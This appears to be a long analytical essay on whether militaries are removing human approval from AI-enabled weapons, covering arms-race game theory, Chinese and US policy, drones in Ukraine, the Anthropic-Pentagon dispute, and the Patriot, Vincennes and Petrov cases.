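Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong term, mainly because militaries spend too little on AI. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more states to be increasing their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent and sometimes as much as 25. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020,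 about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Private companies spent much more, but mostly not on weapons.

Scharre prefers to describe a competition in adoption. AI is more like electricity than a missile, so states compete over how quickly and how well they use it, in their economies as much as in their armed forces. He doesn't find this reassuring, and compares it to poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French progress. Gas increased suffering on both sides and gave neither a significant military advantage, much as both sides in the game can end up with −e. He also accepts the phrase "arms race in speed", if "arms race" is meant as biologists use it, for predators and prey that keep adapting to each other.

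The spending argument was good in 2021 but is weaker now. The $54 billion requested for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group equals more than 7 per cent of the whole 2020 budget, although the two figures count different things. Wallace's definition also requires total military spending to surge in at least two countries because of their rivalry, and one American budget line can't establish that. Still, the sums are no longer small enough to justify dismissing the idea of a race.

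Scharre also warns, Axios reports, that belief in a race can be self-fulfilling, and that national security bureaucracies contribute because they have strong incentives to stay ahead of others. The assurance game shows one way this could happen. Both states might start out 80 per cent sure that the other will keep its humans in the loop, and so keep their own. If officials on each side then say often enough that the other is racing, confidence may fall to 70 per cent and both may remove their humans, even though neither side's weapons or interests had changed. Such talk has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where both sides remove their humans anyway, or in cases where removing them is never the better choice.

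MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that in September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, rejected a slowdown in AI development as "unilateral disarmament". He was speaking about AI in general, and a state could develop AI as fast as it liked while keeping a human to approve each shot. CNAS (2026), the think tank where Scharre works, urges the United States to adopt AI faster and keep it under human control, though people in Beijing may notice only the call for speed.

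A belief in a race could also lead militaries to cut testing. Scharre's best example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous condition in the airflow around its rotors. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The example shows that a military will skip tests when it is in a hurry, but the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline and did not mention a foreign rival. If pressure from a rival had the same effect, e would be higher and both sides would know less about it.

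### What Chinese officers and texts say

American officials often justify greater autonomy by pointing to China. SecurityWeek reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was pursuing greater autonomy for swarms of armed drones and for underwater vehicles, to compete with rivals like China "that could do the same". NSCAI thought Russia and China would probably field AI tested less rigorously than American systems. Scharre considers it "undoubtedly true" that both countries care less about ethics, safety and international law. These claims about ability and carefulness don't show that Chinese commanders want to take humans out of the decision to fire.

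The largest body of evidence on what China's military says in public comes from its official newspaper, the PLA Daily. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles, published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number that explicitly left the final decision, or the responsibility for it, with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Some of this increase reflects more writing about AI, since articles that mention AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513. But the articles about commanders increased faster, from about 4.7 to 6.1 for every 100 that mention AI or unmanned systems. The usual justification is that only a human can bear responsibility for war, which is close to what American officers say.

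The newspaper publishes nothing without official approval, so Lim treats the articles as evidence of what the institution has committed itself to, and makes no claim about officers' private beliefs. There are some signs of real doubt, though. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 journal articles in which Chinese officers and defence experts discuss obstacles to military AI. The South China Morning Post describes a PLA Daily article warning that AI may flatter commanders by confirming what they already think.

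The texts also leave room for much more autonomy. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022) summarises a PLA Daily article that describes the human in the loop as an intermediate stage and predicts that technology will push armed forces towards a human on the loop. Another PLA Daily article, quoted by DT Next, advocates a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". An American reader could take that phrase as a promise of human control or as a fair description of an autonomous weapon.

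China's diplomats have taken a more precise but more permissive position. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a Chinese working paper of 2022 would ban only weapons with all five of these features: they are lethal, leave no possibility of human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, have indiscriminate effects and evolve in uncontrolled ways. A weapon that hunts for people by itself would not be banned if an operator could switch it off. American policy doesn't require a human in the loop either, so the two governments' positions are closer than their rhetoric suggests.

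China's military procurement requests may be better evidence than its newspaper articles. Lim discusses a study by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who examined thousands of these requests and found prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support. They suggest that China's leaders may use AI to compensate for officers they don't fully trust. That motive doesn't depend on American speed, and it would persist even if the United States promised to keep all its humans in the loop. But the study, as Lim reports it, covers software that advises generals much more than drones that pick their own targets, and the two are very different.

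In March 2026 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, said all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control". He was responding to reports about the American military's use of AI, and he warned that the dystopia of *The Terminator* could come true, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. Ten years earlier Work had used the same film to describe America's competitors. Each side says it wants to keep humans in the loop and worries that the other won't. States in an assurance game would say this sincerely, but states in a prisoner's dilemma would also say it, so the statements don't show which game the two sides are in.

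The same goes, so far, for the understanding that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in November 2026. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, attribute the news to the US Treasury Secretary. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. It may raise each government's confidence in the other a little, but without any way to check compliance, it is unlikely to raise that confidence from a low starting point to 75 per cent.

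### What the game leaves out

Nobody has measured g, l or e, and they surely differ between tasks. The same two states could be in a prisoner's dilemma over air defence and have no reason to automate the choice of buildings to bomb. The two states could also have different incentives on the same task, because a country with few trained operators, or one that expects heavy jamming, has more to gain from removing human approval. The game also has only two options, but a state that puts its humans on the loop may get most of the speed and keep some of the protection.

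Some benefits of removing the human also don't depend on the rival's choice. A ship's crew automates its guns because incoming missiles are fast, whether or not a human approved their launch. If b is the total of these benefits to a side, e becomes e − b throughout. If b is larger than e, both sides are better off without human approval and there is no dilemma. Most navies probably see their missile defences this way.

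The most serious omission is the harm that each side's machine errors do to the other side. A machine that fires by mistake in a crisis could start a war that neither side wants. Suppose each side's errors also lower its rival's payoff by 4. If both sides remove humans in the prisoner's dilemma, each then gets −7 instead of −3. Yet neither side's best choice changes, because a state can't protect itself from its rival's errors by keeping its own humans in the loop.

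## Is the human role shrinking in practice?

By late 2026 software was handling more of the steps in an attack, and the American and British governments were reconsidering how much human approval to require. There was much less evidence that armed forces routinely let weapons choose their own targets. The clearest change in combat had come in Ukraine, more because of jamming than policy. In Washington most of the change was still in documents and plans.

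### Jamming and terminal guidance in Ukraine

The number of drones used in the war in Ukraine is a poor measure of autonomy. Drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them every month. At the front, a typical mission on either side still has a pilot for each drone and a commander who decides on the attack. In October 2025 Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities involved about 5,300 Shahed-type drones, nearly 24 for every cruise or ballistic missile, but these normally fly to a place that someone chose before launch.

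Jamming has mainly changed the end of the flight, when the drone is low and close to enemy jammers, and a pilot steering by video most needs the link. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks the target while the picture is still good, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and help with navigation as already routine in Ukraine.

Heavier jamming makes this software more attractive, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a pilot hits 80 per cent of the time if the link lasts until impact, and the software hits 60 per cent of the time once the pilot has picked a target. Under heavy jamming, the link might last until impact on 25 per cent of flights and long enough to pick a target on 75 per cent. The pilot then hits on 20 per cent of flights (0.25 × 0.8) and the software on 45 per cent (0.75 × 0.6), so using the software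 reduces the drones needed per hit from five to about two. Under light jamming, those links might last on 90 and 95 per cent of flights respectively. The unit would then do better to leave the pilot in control, who would hit on 72 per cent of flights, compared with 57 per cent for the software.

CSIS gives neither a hit rate for terminal guidance nor the share of drones that have it, so "routine" could mean one drone in ten or most of them. Both sides also get around jamming by connecting some drones to their pilots with a spool of optical fibre. A radio jammer can't affect the fibre, and the pilot stays in control until impact.

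Whether a unit goes beyond terminal guidance and lets its drones select targets probably depends on how far from the target the pilot's link to the drone fails. If it fails 500 metres away, a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers the last 25 seconds without pilot control, and the pilot has probably already seen the target. If it fails 5 kilometres away, the drone flies without pilot control for more than four minutes, and the pilot may never see what it is about to attack. The unit can then send the drone to a known position, call off the attack or let the software look for a target, which would take humans out of the loop.

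Some units may already have taken humans out of the loop. According to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control. This claim is one sentence in a short news item, and it describes what the drones can do, which may differ from what their operators let them do. "Choose" could also mean anything from finding a truck again after an operator has marked it to searching for a new one.

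### Russia's V2U

CSIS makes stronger claims about a Russian drone called the V2U. It calls the drone "fully autonomous" and says Russia keeps improving it without the ethical and regulatory limits that Western countries observe. But just before this, the same paper says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has only come closest. A few pages later, it says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

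These statements are partly compatible. CSIS uses "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a machine receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without satellites, finds and identifies the target and chooses how to strike it. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon requires only that the machine select and engage targets by itself, so the V2U may qualify without meeting CSIS's higher standard. But the paper describes no attack by a V2U, gives no number of drones and doesn't explain the basis for its claims about what the software does.

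Good evidence of whether a drone chose its own target would be hard to get. A drone that keeps flying without a radio link may be following a truck that its operator marked, heading for a set of coordinates or searching for something to attack, and these can look the same to people on the ground. Wreckage can reveal a camera and a capable computer, but neither shows whether the software selected the last target. Recovered software would be more informative, and flight records better still, but Russia has those records. The V2U may be able to choose its own targets, but how often it does so in combat, and how often correctly, is unproven.

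Campaigners for a ban also describe limited use. They told the Associated Press in November 2026 that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but had not been widely rolled out, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The campaigners want governments to act before such weapons spread, and the CSIS authors want the Pentagon to catch up with Russia. Both have reasons to emphasise how far autonomy has gone, so the fact that neither claims it is common is some evidence that it is not.

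### When software finds the targets

A human can approve every attack and still decide less than before if software does more of the work leading up to the approval. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, the Washington Post reported that the American military used a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which is about one target every minute and a half.

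The pace alone doesn't show whether anyone checked the targets properly. If 50 officers worked around the clock and split the targets evenly, each would have 20 targets and more than an hour for each one. Five officers working the same way would have about seven minutes per target. It is also unclear what "help identify" covered. The chatbot might have found targets that nobody knew about, or sorted a list that analysts had already drawn up.

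Ukraine's Delta system raises a similar issue. It began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers, and CSIS reports that it now combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot. It also distinguishes friendly forces from hostile ones and analyses live video with AI. Commanders still decide on attacks, but they work from a picture that software has put together. Lundgren and Wood worry about this arrangement, in which a human starts from the machine's judgment. CSIS expects such software to eventually make decisions at every step of an attack.

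### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

American joint targeting doctrine sets out how the armed forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document and reported on it two months later, in an article that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts a move from current practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put humans on the loop. The chapter also says American forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future wars and "our adversaries' own advances in AI".

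Other passages are more cautious. The doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply any. It warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix says that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders stay responsible for following the law of war, whatever tools they use.

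The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. That statement describes the present, so it doesn't contradict the new chapter, which is about the future. It is harder to reconcile with the automatic guns on American warships, which the Pentagon's own policy treats as autonomous weapons, unless the Pentagon doesn't count their software as AI.

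In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, another official went further and said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", as the U.S. Department of Defense put it in 2023. An official's assurance to a reporter is also much easier to withdraw than a directive.

The doctrine is good evidence of what American planners expect but poor evidence of what units do, because adopting a doctrine does not buy any weapons or exempt them from the directive's reviews.

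### The overdue directive

The directive itself may change more. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, titled *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). It gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. According to IANS, the Pentagon had not released a revised version by late September, so it wasn't publicly known whether the rules on human judgment and senior review would remain.

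The memorandum would allow the new directive to be stricter or looser than the current one. The new directive must respect the chain of command and also fit a policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Trump didn't specify whether the reviews that autonomous weapons now need are such a barrier. The same policy requires AI systems to be reliable, tested and controllable, but defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition, and the memorandum never mentions a human in the loop.

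Outsiders want different things from the revision. CSIS would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to the software that directs many drones, while Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions. Senator Ruben Gallego is more worried about haste. In a 12 June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he warned that weaker reviews could lead to fratricide and civilian deaths (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*). He added that American forces might lose access to bases abroad after such an incident, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon.

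Congress could also set its own rules. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep humans in authority over the use of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The panel's approval doesn't make the rules law, and "authority" could be interpreted as loosely as "appropriate".

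A rule's wording matters less if programmes don't follow it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after fielding. The division that helps teach those principles had filled three of its 10 posts. The Pentagon has cut the offices that test its weapons.

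The survey covered only ten projects, some at an early stage, and the principles are guidance that doesn't require human approval of attacks. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring for autonomous weapons and some of the projects identify targets automatically.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In April 2026, Hegseth promised Congress a "sub-unified" command, meaning one inside an existing command. By 30 September he was proposing something much bigger, a separate Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for reaching initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

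The command "remains a concept", according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can create it under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the independent budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate committee's defence bill would authorise a similar command, with its own authority to conduct operational tests. Support for including it in the final bill looks weak, judging by the title of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The team planning the command already exists and can influence what the services buy.

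The command's Pentagon-approved mission is to build large numbers of affordable uncrewed machines and to win "the cost exchange", which means spending less on attacks than they cost the enemy. The mission statement doesn't mention human approval. The Army's plans for the command include fielding "autonomous fires" faster, by fiscal year 2028 ("fires" would normally mean artillery and rockets). The term doesn't show whether a human will approve each shot.

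How the command picks its weapons may affect the human role more than its name does. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes a letter in which the command's planners wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". A competition that rewarded only hits per dollar or per minute would favour systems without a human approver, but it might not if it also counted attacks on the wrong targets.

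### Britain's debate

British defence officials were considering in June 2026 whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to a Financial Times report that Semafor summarised. "Our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop," one of them said. Other NATO countries were debating similar changes.

Britain's published policy is looser than this suggests. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, quotes it as requiring "appropriate human oversight". Under its wider framework, Britain promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". Neither requirement clearly obliges a person to choose each target, so Britain could probably give up much human approval without rewriting its policy, just as the Pentagon could.

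The official's argument is also incomplete. Even against an enemy that doesn't care about human approval, removing British operators makes sense only for tasks where being slower would harm Britain more than its own machines' errors would.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic supplies AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. It objected to contract language that, according to Hoodline (2026), would have allowed fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. A federal judge later temporarily blocked the designation and the order to stop using its products.

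According to NDTV, Anthropic said that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better technology and convincing tests could eventually answer the first objection, but the second is one of principle and would remain. If the Post's account of the work Anthropic's chatbot did in the Iran war is right, the company wasn't refusing to help with targeting in general.

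The government's case is largely that commanders who answer to an elected government should decide how to use a lawful weapon, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to overrule them. NSPM-11 doesn't name Anthropic, but it requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" AI that American forces depend on. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum says that dependence on single vendors had left troops exposed. The official who spoke to NOTUS said responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". CSIS makes a related argument that the government should own the software that directs drones, so that a chief executive's decision can't interrupt a war.

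These positions conflict less than they appear to. Someone could agree with Anthropic that the software is too unreliable and with the government that a private contract is the wrong place to settle the matter. The worry about losing a system in wartime is a strong argument against a supplier that can switch off software already in use, but a weaker one against a supplier that refuses certain terms before signing, because the Pentagon can then buy from someone else.

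By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks, which limits what one company can achieve by refusing. It also creates competition between suppliers, separate from any rivalry with China or Russia, because a firm that insists on human approval may lose business to one that doesn't. The dispute shows that the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of fully autonomous weapons open, but not that it had such a weapon ready and was waiting only for Anthropic's software.

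### How much of this is competition?

Competition explains most of the change in Ukraine, if competition includes the ordinary pressure of fighting an enemy. Jamming made hand-flown drones miss, so engineers moved part of the pilot's job into software. A Ukrainian unit under heavy jamming would benefit from terminal guidance even if every Russian drone had a human in the loop, so this isn't a case of one side removing its humans because the other had done so. For the same reason, a promise by both sides to keep human approval would do little to remove that benefit.

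Officials in Washington and London do point to rivals. The targeting doctrine mentions adversaries' advances, the British official predicted their indifference, and NSPM-11 accuses competitors of using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". None of these statements includes an example. They are some evidence of what officials believe, but an official who wanted fewer rules for other reasons would also have reason to cite rivals.

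The timing suggests that other causes matter too. The United States already saw China and Russia as rivals in January 2023, when the Biden administration reissued Directive 3000.09 with its requirements for human judgment and senior review. Since then, AI has improved and the war in Ukraine has shown what drones can do, but the United States also now has a president who regards his predecessors' rules as "undue bureaucracy". NSPM-11 lists that complaint and dependence on single vendors before it mentions foreign competitors. The doctrine may owe less to the change of president, because a Joint Staff spokesperson described its revision as a multi-year process. The planned command's emphasis on cheap drones would make sense against any well-armed enemy, whether or not that enemy kept humans in the loop.

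At the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol restricting such weapons, according to a Ukrainian news report, LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). If pressure from an enemy decided everything, Ukraine should be among the countries most opposed to limits. More than 100 states wanted a new treaty, but Russia obstructed stricter limits and the United States opposed binding rules. The November conference ended with an agreement to keep working on a possible accord until 2028. Ukraine may have risked little by its position, since the talks run by consensus and it could expect Russia to block an agreement.

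In September the American and Russian delegations spent nearly 15 hours revising the draft, IANS reports. They removed a requirement for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack, though the text still says that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. A prisoner's dilemma alone doesn't explain the deletion, because rivals in one should welcome a rule that makes both sides keep humans in the loop. The two countries may have doubted that anyone could enforce the rule, which would fit the competitive explanation. Or each may want the freedom to use such weapons whatever the other does. The second explanation seems at least as likely for the United States, because much of its recent policy aims to remove restrictions in general. On this evidence, competition accounts for most of the change at the front in Ukraine and for a smaller share of the change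 in American policy.

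## What does a human operator add when there are only seconds to decide?

An operator who must approve each attack protects people only by refusing some of them, and only if most of the refused attacks would have been mistakes. An operator who approves whatever the software proposes adds a delay and a record of who approved the attack, and a military could remove that person and lose little. The operator's value therefore depends largely on what they do when the machine is wrong, or when it is right and they misread it. Investigators have reconstructed a few such cases in detail.

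### The Patriot fratricides of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its computer tracks and classifies objects. A human is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, where the system fires unless someone stops it.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on such systems, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, and the Army at first told its units not to use the mode. After crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on it. Hawley unsuccessfully argued for caution in a paper he wrote in 1992.

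The first shootdown came at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, as two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), after the second jet began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. A symbol on the battery's screen showed one coming straight at the crew. The battery sent an identification signal, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams (Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*, 2003).

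The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure. Its crew didn't know, because some power failures set off no cockpit warning. The battery could also have used a second, unencrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The British inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, but there was still a human in the loop because the crew launched the missile themselves.

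About two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody died. Ding (2024) writes in *Machine Failing* that pilots had come to fear flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

By then commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, which switches on its own seeker near the target, found a US Navy F/A-18 and shot it down. The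 pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was 30 and had been on a bombing run near Karbala, according to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*.

The standby rule put a human back into the sequence, since no missile could launch without an order. But the officer who gave the order didn't realise he was approving an engagement. An Army board later recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and believes the crew never knew they were shooting at an F/A-18. White's father, an Air Force veteran, also said he didn't hold the "young men responsible" (Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

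### Were the crews too trusting?

The inquiries agreed that the Army had trained its crews to trust the system. The British board found that crews learned to react quickly and engage early, and that they practised more against generic threats than against false alarms or the threats Iraq was known to have. It also found that the computer would probably have changed its classification of the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing. That doesn't make waiting a good rule, because a crew that waited might have been killed if the classification had been correct.

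The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly stopped them all. But the board thought a "largely automatic" protocol, with operators who trusted the software, suited a heavy missile attack and was a poor match for this war, in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

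Those numbers show how a system can seem reliable and still be dangerous. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But crews made their decisions when an alert appeared. American batteries carried out 11 engagements, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their targets were friendly. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even very rare misclassifications produce a large share of the alerts. The system's accuracy across all aircraft was therefore a poor reason for a crew to trust the symbol during an alert.

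Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, diagnosed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. He traced it more to the Army's habits than to individuals. Earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified targets, but this never reached the training courses. Units assigned inexperienced people to key posts and drilled them in routines. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

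Ding is less sure that better crews would have helped much. The identification equipment worked badly, and operators had very little time or information to overrule the computer. He blames a development process in which the Army and its contractor did not find out whether operators could cope until the end, when it was too late to change the design.

Ding seems closer to the truth about the Tornado. Automation bias means neglecting an available check, and this crew had hardly any checks available. They made the one identification check they could and got no reply, which is what they would have expected from a real missile. The trust that Hawley describes probably did more harm at higher levels, where people who had months to consider the classification criteria accepted ones broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The British board thought the criteria should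 have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.

Both the Defense Science Board and Hawley wanted more human control afterwards. The Air Force went further and required batteries to get its specific approval before firing at anything, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get approval, so Hawley describes the decision as taking Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

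### The Vincennes, where the data were right

On 3 July 1988 the American warship Vincennes was fighting Iranian patrol boats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off and flew towards the ship. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that automates much of the work of classifying aircraft and matching weapons to them. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

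The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the Vincennes' crew concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter (Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*). The official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The investigators suspected that the crew had misread the data because they expected an attack, and that "stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" had played a major part (Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*).

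Ding collects evidence that this explanation understates the designers' responsibility. The display showed altitude as a number, but not whether it was rising or falling. To find out, an operator had to compare readings taken at different times, in their head or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s and had served on ships with its forerunners, argued unsuccessfully for a trend indicator. His managers had some reasonable objections, such as limited space on the screen. Someone on the Vincennes may also have mistaken the decreasing distance to the airliner for a decreasing altitude.

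Another reconstruction, by the naval officer Kristen Dotterway, concerns the numbers that Aegis gives to the objects it tracks. The airliner was number 4474. Aegis may have automatically replaced that number with one from another American ship and reused 4474 for a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then checked 4474 on the computer would have seen that the Navy aircraft was descending. If that is what happened, the crew received accurate data about the wrong aircraft, because nothing warned them that the number had been reassigned.

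Accurate altitude data did not guarantee a correct decision aboard the Vincennes, although someone who wants machines to decide could cite the case because the humans were wrong and the sensors weren't. Aegis had data on the aircraft's altitude but not on who was in it, so an automatic mode might have fired at the airliner or spared it, depending on rules written beforehand. The case is better evidence that a human check can fail even with minutes to decide. The captain had more than three minutes, over three times as long as the Patriot crew, but the extra time didn't correct the false report of a descent. A second person whose only job was to read the altitude twice, ten seconds apart, might have corrected it.

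### What Petrov knew

Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly rejected a warning of an American missile attack. In September 1983, the Soviet Union was on alert for American retaliation because its forces had just shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Just after midnight on 26 September, a new satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, then reported four more. Petrov was the officer on duty, and he had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

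Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the warning. He thought that a country starting a nuclear war would send far more than five missiles. Ground radars, which worked independently of the satellites, had detected nothing. The satellite system was also new, and he didn't fully trust it. He was checking the warning against information that wasn't on his screen.

The Patriot crew could have used the same sort of knowledge, such as which anti-radiation missiles Iraq was likely to have or where British jets would be descending that night, but they didn't have it to hand. Petrov also had minutes to decide, because a missile from the United States takes about half an hour to arrive. And his decision wasn't final, because others would have decided whether to retaliate.

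People retell Petrov's story because he was right. An officer with the same doubts during a real attack would have delayed the warning, and Petrov admitted that he had partly guessed. One good guess shows that a human can add something a sensor can't, but we can learn very little from it about how often operators would.

### What experiments have found

Accident reports are a poor guide to how common automation bias is, because they leave out the cases in which an operator checks the screen and gets it right. Experiments can measure it better. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students had to watch a set of gauges during a simulated flying task. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right and told them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it missed the event about 41 per cent of the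 time, compared with about 3 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the students knew the gauges were reliable.

These two errors correspond roughly to the two human roles. The main risk for a supervisor on the loop is missing what the machine misses, while an operator in the loop is more likely to approve what the machine wrongly proposes. Moving a person from one role to the other therefore changes which mistakes they are likely to make, but may not reduce the total. The participants were students with little at stake. Trained crews might do better, though they would also be more tired and more frightened.

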